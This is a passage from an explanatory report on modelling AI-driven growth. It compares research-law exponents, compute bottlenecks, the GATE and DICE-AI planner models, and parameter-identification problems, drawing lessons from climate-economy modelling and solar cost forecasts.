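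A sceptic can answer that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the largest training runs, so better software doesn't allow more of them. Davidson replies that over the past decade training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments must have fallen, yet algorithms kept improving. This history is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the number of researchers and the total amount of compute were both rising. Progress might have been even faster with more large experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that a runaway in software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to training runs, but nobody knows whether they do.

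In the worked example, suppose AI automates all the research, so that labour is compute times software efficiency. If better software leaves the number of useful experiments unchanged, the exponent to compare with β is α, which at 0.225 is far below β's 0.6. If better software proportionally reduces the compute each experiment needs, the exponent is α + ζ, or 0.9, which is well above 0.6. In that case, starting from fivefold growth, the equation reaches infinity in about two years.

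The second calculation may count the same gain twice. Experiments have presumably been needing less compute all along, so an estimate of β from past progress that counted compute as raw chips would already include this benefit. A measured β of 0.6 would then equal a true difficulty of 1.275 minus the 0.675 offset by the compute savings. The right comparison would be 0.9 against 1.275, and there would be no runaway. Adding the savings to the model would therefore require raising β as well. METR took its range for β from other AI models and from asking around, so it is unclear which version of β the range describes.

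Davidson concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. Within that range, limited compute would be unlikely to stop a runaway early on but could well do so later. He puts the chance of at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10% to 40%. Epoch AI considers a runaway in software alone unlikely, partly because earlier automation of programming had not dramatically sped up science. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed by late 2026 weakens that evidence. It does not settle the dispute about compute, because Anthropic's supply of chips was also growing quickly. The dispute is about what happens when that supply is fixed.

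## Modelling who invests and what the investment displaces

Raising the world's AI computing capacity 2.6-fold every year would require someone to buy the chips with money that could have been spent on something else. METR and the AI Futures Project set the growth of compute and staff by hand, so their models don't have to represent who invests or what the investment displaces. A modeller who wants investment to respond to events has to decide both. Climate modellers have disagreed about these choices since the 1990s, and their estimates of the cost of climate policy depend heavily on them.

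### What research costs the rest of the economy

Scientists and research budgets are limited, so more research in one field can mean less in another. Economists call this crowding out. In *Induced technological change and the attractiveness of CO2 abatement policies*, Goulder and Schneider (1999) modelled an economy in which firms do research for profit. In their model, a carbon tax makes low-carbon research more profitable, so firms doing that research hire scientists away from other industries, where progress slows.

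According to the IPCC, the UN panel that reviews climate research, innovation of this kind lowers the carbon tax needed for a given amount of abatement, but crowding out reduces the saving. A given carbon tax can cost more with induced innovation than without it, because the tax brings about more abatement when firms innovate. In the model, a carbon tax alone is the cheapest way to reach an emissions target if one firm's research does not help other firms.

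In the ENTICE model, Popp assumed that half of any new energy research comes at the expense of other research. Because research earns society about four times as much as ordinary investment, each dollar of displaced research counts as $4 of lost investment in machines and buildings. A dollar of energy research therefore costs the economy $3, made up of the dollar itself and $2 of lost capital. Under this assumption, leaving out induced innovation overstated the welfare cost of an optimal carbon tax by 9.4%. Popp also ran the model with no displacement and with full displacement.

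| Share of new energy research that displaces other research | Full cost of $1 of energy research | Welfare gain from induced innovation |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 | About 45% |
| Half (Popp's main case) | $3 | 9.4% |
| All | $5 | About 2% |

The assumed opportunity cost removed about four-fifths of the gain that ENTICE would otherwise have shown. In the main case, the gain came from cheaper abatement, while emissions and temperature hardly changed.

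The effect was also modest in R&DICE, the version of DICE that Nordhaus published in 2002. It treats total research as fixed, so every dollar for energy research comes out of other research. Innovation lowered carbon dioxide concentrations and temperature by about half as much as substitution did in the ordinary DICE, where the economy replaces carbon-based energy with capital and labour. R&DICE allows no substitution, so it does not show what the two would do together. It also can't show how much of the weak result comes from the fixed research budget.

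Sue Wing's *Induced Technical Change and the Cost of Climate Policy* reached the opposite conclusion with a model of the American economy. Induced innovation had a large benefit in the model, mostly because industries could reallocate the knowledge they already had. An economy that can respond to a carbon tax by using existing knowledge differently does not have to move as many scientists away from other work.

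How much induced innovation lowers costs also depends on the policy question. Goulder and Mathai (2000), in *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change*, found that it could cut costs a great deal under a fixed climate target, but typically much less under cost-benefit analysis. A strict target forces the economy to make expensive emissions cuts, so innovation can save more.

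Models with a fixed number of scientists, such as the Acemoglu model, assume complete crowding out. The loss is easy to overlook because it falls on dirty technology. In the earlier example, dirty technology would have become three times as productive during the 27 years clean technology took to catch up, if the scientists had stayed in dirty research. Society gives up that improvement in exchange for lower emissions. If the scientists had come from medical research, the loss would have been in medicine instead.

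For AI, the modeller has to ask how the people, money and chips would otherwise have been used. *GATE* takes research spending out of world output, so more AI research means less consumption or less investment in ordinary capital. But it holds productivity outside AI constant, so moving scientists into AI can't slow progress in any other field. In a scenario where AI companies hire a large share of the world's best engineers, the model therefore leaves out the progress lost in the fields where they would otherwise have worked. This omission matters less once AI systems do most of the research, because chips then become the scarce input.

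### Who decides, and how far ahead they look

Suppose a research programme costs $100, and anyone can carry it out in any year. It saves society $2 in the first year, and the saving grows by 10% a year for the next sixty years as more people use the technology. The interest rate is 5%.

A planner with perfect foresight compares doing the research now with doing it next year. Waiting avoids about $5 of interest but gives up this year's saving from the research, so the planner invests once the saving passes $5 a year, in year 10. A firm makes the same comparison but counts only the part of the saving it can keep. In a model solved year by year without foresight, investment occurs only when one year's saving covers the whole cost.

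| Decision-maker | What it counts as the gain | Year of investment |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with perfect foresight | Every saving in every later year | 10 |
| Firm that captures half the gain | Half of every later saving | 17 |
| Firm that captures a tenth of the gain | A tenth of every later saving | 34 |
| Model solved year by year | This year's saving only | 42 |

The technology is the same in all four rows. A modeller who fits a research equation to one kind of decision-maker and then simulates another will get the timing of progress wrong by decades, even if the equation is correct.

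The difference between forward-looking and year-by-year models is largest when governments announce a policy in advance. Goulder's *Induced Technological Change and Climate Policy* treats the value of early announcement as one of the main questions that models of induced innovation can answer. Suppose a government announces a carbon tax that will start in ten years, and the relevant research takes five years. A forward-looking firm starts research in year five and has the technology ready when the tax begins. In a year-by-year model, the firm starts research only when the tax begins and has the technology in year fifteen.

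Few builders of year-by-year models make their investors this short-sighted. They usually write a rule instead, such as spending a fixed share of revenue on research. A rule may be closer to how companies behave, but it is still an assumption, so the modeller has to check that it makes sense under each policy. In *Formulation Experiments with a Simple Climate/Economy Model*, Fiddaman (1995) replaced the optimiser in Nordhaus's model with decision rules for people of limited foresight, and tested endogenous energy technology along with other changes. These tests generally implied much more abatement than Nordhaus had recommended.

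### GATE's three modules

Each year in GATE, a planner with perfect foresight divides world output among consumption, AI chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital, and divides computing capacity between training AI systems and running them. The planner discounts the future at 5% a year.

The AI development module turns spending into effective compute through the research law. Chips wear out or become obsolete at 30% a year, and buying many at once is expensive. Let x be the chips bought in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. With the default settings, the average price per chip, relative to its normal price, is

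((2x + 1)⁴ − 1) / (8x)

| Chips bought in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Average price, relative to normal |
|---|---|
| 30% (enough to replace losses) | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |

The 2 in the formula is a timescale in years, which *GATE* bases on a study of 635 chip factories that took 1.6 to 2.2 years to build, depending on the region. The exponent of 4 reflects a judgment that the chip supply chain is especially hard to expand. It may be too high, since under this formula, expanding capacity 2.6-fold in a year, as the world recently did, would cost about 15 times the normal price.

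GATE's automation module starts with AI able to do 10% of the tasks in the economy. The share rises with the logarithm of training compute and by default reaches 100% at about 3 × 10³⁶ operations. Running a system for longer can partly make up for a smaller training run, with a hundredfold increase in running compute equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. GATE then converts the compute assigned to each task into a number of "digital workers", each doing as much as one person.

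GATE's macroeconomic module combines human and digital workers with capital to produce output. Tasks are complements, so the ones that AI can't do limit total output. With no prior automation and the same capital, if unlimited digital workers took over 30% of tasks, output would be about 1.8 times as large. This assumes that displaced workers move freely to the remaining tasks. If they left the workforce, output would be about 1.4 times as large. GATE offers only these two options for displaced workers.

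Users can also switch on two other features that restrain investment. The research-spillover add-on makes the planner undervalue research, as a firm would if competitors copied its ideas. The planner bases its whole plan on this mistaken belief and never corrects it, even when research turns out better than expected. The uncertainty add-on has the planner consider several possible automation curves, some of which level off before AI can do everything. All the curves are the same at first, and the planner rules one out only when AI passes the point where that curve levels off.

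### What GATE predicted, and what critics made of it

With GATE's default settings, the planner immediately moves a large part of the world economy into AI. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The planner invests this much because workers earn about $50 trillion a year worldwide, which makes reaching full automation sooner very valuable. World output grows by 23% in 2027, and growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks.

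Epoch AI expected the add-ons to moderate these results more than they did. With all three add-ons on, output still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. Uncertainty cuts the first year's AI spending to about 15% of output when the planner sees a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30%. The spillover add-on alone barely changes first-year spending, which is surprising because Potlogea and Ho made the planner undervalue research tenfold.

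The low returns exponent, λ, may explain why GATE appears robust to spillovers. As *GATE* describes the spillover add-on, the planner treats each research budget as though it were a tenth of its true size. With GATE's default λ of 0.14, this slows expected progress by only 28%, whereas a firm that kept a tenth of the gain from its research would see its reward fall by 90%. The add-on also leaves the value of buying chips unchanged, and chips are a large part of the early spending. GATE's apparent robustness is therefore weak evidence that spillovers don't matter.

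In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub admired GATE and recommended it for a journal, but thought a planner was a poor guide to policy. He suggested adding taxes and subsidies that push investment away from the planner's choice. He also doubted that companies necessarily invest too little. They ignore the benefits their research gives others, but also the risks it creates, such as dangerous weapons or political instability. In a market where the winner takes most of the profit, they may overspend to get ahead. Golub's other main objection was that GATE holds constant how well humans and AI work together, although an AI that assists an expert today might replace or supervise that expert later.

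In the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) were harsher about the numbers. Both put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand, since nearly every sector would have to expand at an unprecedented pace. They also objected to using a single number for how easily any task can replace any other, even tasks as different as trimming hedges and driving buses. Benzell found that the most pessimistic settings GATE allowed still produced 10% growth by 2030. Users who expect AI to have little effect on growth therefore cannot represent that view, which is a serious problem for a scenario tool.

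Epoch AI agreed with part of this. Potlogea and Ho call 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They also note that critics attack the model from both sides, since some AI researchers think it is too cautious about AI improving itself. They argue that adding brakes until the answer looks reasonable would only build the modeller's expectations into the model. That is a fair warning, but it applies equally to choosing which brakes to make optional.

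As of the end of 2026, GATE's default path has clearly failed as a forecast. GATE puts actual spending on AI computing at about $200 billion in 2024. Even if that had grown tenfold since, it would be under 2% of world output, compared with a fifth or a quarter on the default path. The world economy also shows no sign of growing at several times its usual 3% a year.

The failure is harder to interpret, because a planner's path describes what would be best, not what people will do. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They suggest that investors might hold back for several reasons, including fear of regulation or heavy taxes, uncertainty about robots, and assuming that the future will resemble the past. They say they can't tell which reason matters most, or whether investors know something the model leaves out. A gap this large could come from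 an error in almost any part of GATE, so it is weak evidence about whether actual investment is too low.

Climate modellers deal with the same problem by comparing DICE's optimal run with a business-as-usual run, in which the world average carbon price is only about $6 a tonne in 2020. They do not treat the optimal run as a forecast. An AI model with a planner needs a similar baseline that uses investment figures from company accounts. The difference between the two runs then measures how far actual behaviour departs from the model's optimal plan.

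GATE's results should also be treated with caution because the model, like the energy models with learning curves, can get stuck at a local optimum. The developers test for this by solving a simpler version with fewer choices, which should never find a better solution than the full one. Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and check whether the result persists.

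### An AI sector inside DICE

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds an AI industry to DICE-2023 to create a model called DICE-AI. Its planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI capital and abatement. AI raises productivity across the economy by speeding up research, though with a positive β. It also automates tasks, which raises capital's share of income.

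In one of the model's two scenarios, AI resembles earlier computers and the internet, and output per person grows by about 2.1% a year in the long run, compared with 1.8% in DICE by 2100. In the other, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% in 2100.

The best share of output to invest in AI falls at first and later rises. If AI only sped up research, the best share would decline over time, because early ideas are the easiest to find. If AI only automated tasks, the share would generally rise, because the gains from automation build up slowly. With both effects and no climate damage, the planner in the modest future invests about 2.1% of output in AI in 2050 and 3.7% in 2100. A model that fixed the share at its current level would miss both the decline and the rise.

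In DICE-AI, investment in AI also crowds out investment in other capital. An ordinary factory can't become a data centre once it is built. In the industrial-revolution case, AI is so profitable that the planner stops replacing some of the capital in the rest of the economy, which shrinks for a while. Emissions from the rest of the economy therefore fall temporarily, while emissions from data centres surge.

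In DICE-AI, cutting emissions raises the optimal level of AI investment because climate damage reduces future output and therefore the return on AI capital. With weak climate policy, the optimal AI share in 2100 is 3.3% of output in the modest future and 5.1% in the industrial-revolution future. A 2 °C limit raises these shares to 3.7% and 12.7%.

These shares are far below GATE's, although both models have a planner who looks ahead, because the models differ in what AI can do. In GATE, AI eventually does all human work, and effective compute gets cheaper through research the planner pays for. In DICE-AI, the AI industry's productivity follows an exogenous path, and Ye and colleagues chose the strength of AI's effects to match published growth estimates or past industrial revolutions. DICE-AI has no loop in which better AI produces better AI, so it is of little use for studying a takeoff.

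### What a planner leaves out of AI

Several competing AI companies may each pay for a similar training run, whereas a planner would pay for only one. Benzell suggested dividing GATE's training compute by five, to account for the five leading labs, and guessed that this might delay progress by only a year. If effective compute grows thirteenfold a year, as METR assumes, a fivefold loss takes about seven and a half months to make up. Duplication therefore makes AI development much more expensive without delaying it much, as long as effective compute keeps growing that fast.

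Competition also makes companies spend more, even when the prize is no bigger. Suppose labs race for a prize, and each lab's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Two equal labs will together spend half the value of the prize, and five will spend 80% of it. Spillovers reduce spending by making the prize smaller than the benefit to society. If the winner keeps a tenth of that benefit, the five labs will together spend only 8% of the benefit. Fradkin guessed that spillovers matter more than racing, so that companies still invest too little overall. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to be confident, so a scenario modeller should try both overinvestment and underinvestment.

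GATE's planner can move a quarter of world output into AI because it controls all of that output. A company can spend only what it earns, borrows or raises from investors. If investors supply half of a lab's research budget, then lose confidence and stop funding it, research effort halves. With λ at 0.6, progress slows by about 34%, even though the technology hasn't changed. A model without a finance limit can't produce that scenario. The simplest way to add one is to cap each lab's spending at its revenue plus an amount of outside money that the modeller sets for each scenario.

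Labs also have to divide their chips between research and customers. GATE splits compute between training and running AI systems, but its research uses money, not chips, so experiments never compete with customers for compute. They would in METR's equation, where software progress depends on research compute. With the compute exponent of 0.675 from the previous section's worked example, a lab that halves its research chips slows its software progress by 37%.

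This split affects what happens when a government blocks public release but allows research. Suppose a lab uses half its chips to serve customers, and its capacity grows 2.6-fold a year. If the government bans release, the lab can move all its chips to research, and its software progress immediately speeds up by about 60%. But if customers were paying for half of its new chips, its capacity grows only 1.8-fold a year after the ban. After a little under two years, the lab has fewer research chips than it would have had without the ban.

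## Estimating the parameters when every input grows at once

The estimate that halving a lab's research chips slows its software progress by 37% depends on a compute exponent of 0.675. With an exponent of 0.225, the slowdown would be only 14%. It is hard to tell from past data which exponent is right, because labs have expanded their compute and staff together. Climate modellers had the same problem with learning curves. Solar power got cheaper as cumulative production rose, but over the same years governments funded research, factories grew and other industries made useful discoveries.

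### How steady progress can look like learning

Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2014, set out the problem in a few lines of algebra. Suppose the cost of a product falls for two reasons. Experience lowers it with a true learning elasticity b, and progress from other sources lowers it by h a year, however much the industry produces. If output has long grown at a steady rate g, cumulative output also grows at g, so

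rate of cost decline = h + b × g

A researcher who plots cost against cumulative output, and ignores h, divides this rate by g:

measured b = b + h / g

The growth rate g depends on cost too, because cheaper products sell more. Let z be the growth in sales at constant prices, and ε the price elasticity, the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1%. If prices fall as fast as costs,

g = (z + ε × h) / (1 − ε × b)

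In Nordhaus's example, z is 4% a year, h is 1% and ε is 1. With a true b of zero, output grows by 5% a year and cost falls by 1%, so the measured b is 0.2. An industry that learns nothing from experience therefore appears to have a learning rate of 13%. With a true b of 0.25, output grows by 6.7% a year and cost falls by 2.7%. The measured b is 0.4, so the learning rate appears to be 24% when it is actually 16%.

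The bias is upward when ε × b is below 1, which at a b of 0.25 covers every price elasticity below 4. Nordhaus's working paper reverses this inequality, as does Nordhaus's (2011) summary for a National Research Council workshop. Steady growth is impossible when ε × b is above 1, because each fall in cost then brings in enough extra sales to cause a larger fall, much like the runaway in AI research.

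A biased b does not distort a forecast that continues the past trend, but it causes errors when a modeller uses the model to compare policies. In the example with no learning, a model with b at 0.2 and output growing by 5% a year correctly predicts that cost falls by 1% a year. If a subsidy then doubles output growth to 10%, the model predicts a 2% annual fall, but cost still falls by only 1%.

A spurious b also affects which technologies a model chooses, because an optimising model subtracts the later savings that each unit brings from that unit's cost. Nordhaus calculated that a spurious b of 0.2, at a discount rate of 5%, makes the total marginal cost of output look 51% too low if output grows by 3% a year, and 39% too low if it grows by 10%. Those figures seem too high for the steady growth assumed in the rest of the argument. With steady growth, the later savings are b × g / (r + b ×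 g) of the unit's cost, where r is the discount rate, or 11% at 3% growth and 29% at 10% growth. Errors as large as those Nordhaus calculated would require a young technology, whose yearly output is large compared with everything produced so far. Modellers mostly apply learning curves to young technologies, so the warning holds, but the size of the error varies a lot.

### Nordhaus's tests on American data

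Nordhaus first studied productivity in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2007. A time trend alone gave growth of 1.05% a year, and a learning curve alone gave a b of 0.278. With both in the same equation, b rose to 2.15. For that estimate to be right, experience would have had to raise productivity by about 8% a year while something else lowered it by about 7%. According to the 2011 summary, the errors from the learning curve alone had a correlation of 0.89 from one year to the next, so sixty years of data contain far fewer than sixty independent observations.

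The other test covered 34 industries over periods of up to sixty years. Without a time trend, only four industries had a b between 0 and 0.5, the range Nordhaus considered plausible. The median was 1.16, which would mean cost falls by 55% with each doubling of cumulative output. When Nordhaus added a time trend, the new estimates were almost uncorrelated with the old ones (a correlation of 0.009).

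Established industries such as textiles and railways make learning curves look more biased than they are for new energy technologies, because the bias is h / g and these industries grow slowly. If output grows by 3% a year, 1% a year of outside progress adds 0.33 to the measured b. If output grows by 30% a year, as solar power's has in some periods, the same progress adds only 0.03. Outside progress in solar power may have been much faster than 1% a year, though, and its rate can't be estimated from a learning curve.

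### Separating experience from time and scale

Researchers can separate the effect of experience from the effect of time if they find a period when output changed for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, used military production in the Second World War, when governments ordered weapons whether or not costs had fallen. Production also did not follow a smooth trend, which made the two effects easier to distinguish. The study attributes roughly half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a time trend.

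Nordhaus was therefore right that a simple learning curve exaggerates learning, but experience still accounted for a large part of the fall in cost. If the same split applied to solar power, a measured learning rate of 20% would correspond to a true rate of about 10%. The split may not apply, because experience accounts for a larger share of the fall in cost when output grows faster, and wartime output grew very fast.

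Simple learning curves also credit experience with cost reductions that come from scale. *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology* (Pratama, Gidden and colleagues, 2025) measures experience by the number of units built, instead of total capacity, and gives the size of units and projects a separate exponent. In its illustration, building a thousand 1-megawatt units and building eight 125-megawatt units both bring the cost down from $100 to $6 per kilowatt. A simple learning curve treats the two routes as the same. But engineers cannot keep enlarging a unit forever, so an industry that relied on scale will see its costs level off sooner.

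Offshore wind shows how misleading the combined figure can be. A simple curve gives it a slightly negative learning rate, which implies that turbines became more expensive as more were built. When Pratama and colleagues separated the effect of turbine size from that of the number built, they found that larger turbines had cut costs significantly, but that costs still rose with the number of turbines. Part of that rise may be because developers moved to deeper water, farther from shore. For technologies that depend heavily on scale, a simple curve underestimates the fall in cost while units are growing and overestimates it once they approach their maximum size.

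### Returns to research in software

The research law has the same weakness. If effort and technology both grow at steady rates, the law requires that

λ / β = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort

The data then identify only the ratio of the two exponents. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for less extreme cases. If the logarithms of effort and technology have a correlation of c, a sample of n observations estimates the separate exponents about as well as n × (1 − c²) observations with uncorrelated inputs would. For American productivity and research from 1948 to 2014, c is 0.974, so 67 years of data are equivalent to about three.

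When they fitted the law to these data, they estimated λ at 1.3 (standard error 0.8) and β at 5.4 (standard error 2.5). Their estimate of the ratio λ/β was much more precise, at 0.25 (standard error 0.06), but it holds only if λ is positive. They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that measured research had no effect on productivity.

Estimates for software are higher. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill compared progress in three AI subfields with the number of people who had published papers in each.

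| Technology | λ/β | Range | Measure of research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish chess engine (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Research input to chess software |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Authors of published papers |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Authors of published papers |
| Compute needed to run AI (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Staff at leading AI labs |

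Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up only if the ratio is above 1. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Chess has the best data and the lowest estimate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that the median estimates for four other areas of software are above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin.

The ratio estimated for language models is probably too high for a scenario with fixed compute. Chan and colleagues point out that compute and software improved together, so some of the progress credited to software may have needed the extra compute. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which makes the ratio too low. Counting only one field's authors misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped, which can bias the ratio in either direction.

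The same measurement of software progress can support a runaway or rule one out, depending on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli divides an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year by a staff growth rate of 0.86 to get a ratio of 1.07. If compute for experiments also counts as research effort, the denominator rises to 1.15 and the ratio falls to 0.80. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, which would make the ratio more than 4.

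The speed of a runaway depends on the difference between λ and β, so Chan and colleagues need both exponents. They average Ho and Whitfill's figures to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They assume that software efficiency starts out doubling every 4.5 months, and find that after full automation the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which Tadepalli's model rules out because researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

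Modelers can introduce further errors when they copy a ratio into a model. *GATE* takes a ratio of 1.25 for software from Erdil and colleagues, assumes a λ of 0.4 and derives a β of 0.32. But it uses a λ of 0.14 to calculate the constant that sets the speed of progress. A model run with a λ of 0.14 and a β of 0.32 has a ratio of 0.44, well below the threshold that the original estimate exceeded.

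### Can compute replace researchers?

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first estimate of how easily AI labs can substitute compute for researchers, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with one observation per lab per year, 27 in all. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage rise in compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. It equals 1 / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the substitution parameter. A σ above 1 means extra labour can make up for scarce compute.

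Wages rose over the period while compute got much cheaper, and labs used far more compute per employee. The main estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make a compute bottleneck unlikely. When Whitfill and Wu instead assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, they estimated σ at −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The true value can't be negative, but zero is within the margin of error, and a σ of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help without more large experiments.

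| Check | σ for compute | σ for large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Data from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for feedback | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks on data and prices as qualitatively similar. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell below 1, which reverses its meaning.

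Neither column is strong evidence. Labs may have bought more compute per researcher mainly because they found that larger models perform better, and a regression on prices would then wrongly attribute the increase to easy substitution. The estimate for large experiments has a more basic flaw, because Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute. They set it at one-third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments a lab could run therefore never changes in their data, and training compute appears on both sides of the equation. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. A scenario modeller should run both cases, since the data do not favour either.

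### How fast does software improve?

Estimates of software progress differ partly because researchers measure different things. Most fix a level of performance and track how much compute it takes to reach it.

| What researchers measured | Data | Gain in efficiency per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to run AI at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | Prices of open-weight models, April 2024 to November 2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
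| Compute to train a language model to a fixed level | 231 models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed level | ImageNet benchmark | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | Old model designs, retrained with and without each innovation | 1.09-fold | None reported |

Tadepalli gives half the weight to the figure for running AI and splits the rest equally among the other three, because the cost of running AI determines how many automated researchers a lab can afford. The pooled estimate is about 2.5-fold a year.

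*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and co-authors, December 2025) found much faster progress. It combines many benchmarks into a single index and attributes about 0.27 points of the index's annual growth to compute and 0.30 to software. Chan and colleagues cite this result as a doubling of training efficiency every 4.5 months, or more than sixfold a year. Software progress here is a residual, the growth that compute does not explain. Outsiders usually have to estimate how much compute a lab used, and if they overestimate its growth, they underestimate software progress.

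The lowest estimate in the table may matter most for a scenario in which compute stops growing. Researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves about 2.6 for everything else. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is one of these scale-dependent innovations because it helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would keep the gains it already has at that scale, but it might find new ones much more slowly than a 2.5-fold or sixfold trend implies. A modeller should therefore not carry either trend unchanged into a compute freeze.

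### What would break the tie

A useful shock would change one input for reasons unrelated to how well the research was going, as the war changed weapons production. Export controls that cut a lab's chip supply or a delay in building a data centre could provide one. If the lab's staff stayed the same and its research compute halved, we could tell from the fall in software progress whether the compute exponent is closer to 0.675 or 0.225. Cutting a failing project's budget would not provide this evidence, because the project was already slowing down.

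Sudden changes in staff could do the same for the labour exponent. If a third of a lab's researchers left and its compute did not change, progress would slow by 9% with a labour exponent of 0.225 and by 24% with one of 0.675. In practice, the researchers who leave may be better or worse than average, and the remaining staff may take a while to pick up their work.

Estimating β requires a different kind of event, a period of constant effort, because β describes how progress slows as the technology improves. If software efficiency had been rising fivefold a year, then after a year of constant effort the annual rate would have fallen to about 2.3-fold with a β of 0.6, but only to about threefold with a β of 0.3. No leading lab has had a reason to hold its effort constant for a year, though a pause or a funding crisis might force one to.

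Labs could also measure the returns to compute without waiting for a crisis, by randomly giving some research teams twice as much compute as others and comparing what they achieve. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate how well labour substitutes for compute.

Existing trials test only the effect of AI on people's work. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced software developers to supply 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. A later trial with 57 developers was less reliable, because they were selective about which tasks they submitted and did not report their time accurately. Such trials, often called uplift studies, can measure how much AI adds to research labour. A model also needs an estimate of how much faster technology improves when research labour increases, which these trials cannot provide.

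Labs could help most by publishing how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports. Whitfill and Wu had to assume a constant one-third because they lacked these figures.

### How weak identification shows in a model's output

When the data cannot separate two parameters, very different models can fit the past equally well. In the earlier worked example, the labour exponent is 0.225, the compute exponent is 0.675 and β is 0.6. If staff double every year, compute grows 2.6-fold a year and there is no further automation, growth in software efficiency settles at 3.8-fold a year. Swapping the two exponents and lowering β to 0.51 gives the same settled growth, so a modeller with only that trend could choose either version.

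The two versions give different forecasts as soon as a policy freezes compute while staff keep doubling. Software growth eventually falls to 1.3-fold a year in the original, but only to 2.5-fold in the swapped version. A modeller who publishes just one version presents a guess about the exponents as an estimate of the policy's effect. Keeping at least two versions that fit the past and running every policy through each avoids this.

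Random simulations can also exaggerate uncertainty when a modeller draws related parameters separately. In the American productivity data, drawing λ and β separately, each one standard error from its central value, can give a ratio as low as 0.06 or as high as 0.74. The data support a much narrower range of roughly 0.19 to 0.31. It is better to draw the ratio and λ, then calculate β from them.

A simulated probability near one-half can be another symptom of this estimation problem. In Tadepalli's model, a runaway requires the cost of running AI to fall fast enough and the share of research tasks that only people can do to shrink fast enough. Across 200,000 simulations, 56% met the cost condition, 85% met the task condition, and 49% met both. Tadepalli cautions that 49% is not the probability of a runaway, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

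The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the variation in whether a runaway happens, more than the five other inputs combined. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress had a runaway, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. The central estimate is also sensitive to which studies it includes. Leaving out the study of gains that do not depend on scale, while keeping the relative weights of the others, would raise Tadepalli's ratio from 1.07 to about 1.26. Using only that study would lower it to about 0.1.

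## Setting cost floors, ceilings and limits on growth

A learning curve or research equation has no end point, so technology in a model keeps improving unless the modeller adds a limit. Climate modellers have mostly used cost floors, which stop a technology's cost from falling below a set level, and caps on how fast the economy can build it. They set these limits far too tight for solar power.

### The solar projections

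Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, compared 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020 with the actual decline. The projections came from nine teams in AMPERE, a project that compared climate-economy models. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year.

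| | Fall per year | Fall over ten years | 2020 cost of a system that cost $100 in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% | $77 |
| Most optimistic projection | Under 6% | Under 46% | Over $54 |
| Actual | 15% | 80% | $20 |

A cost that fell steadily by 15% a year would have dropped below the average projection for 2020 in less than two years. By 2014, when the teams reported their results, it would have been below all of their projections for 2020.

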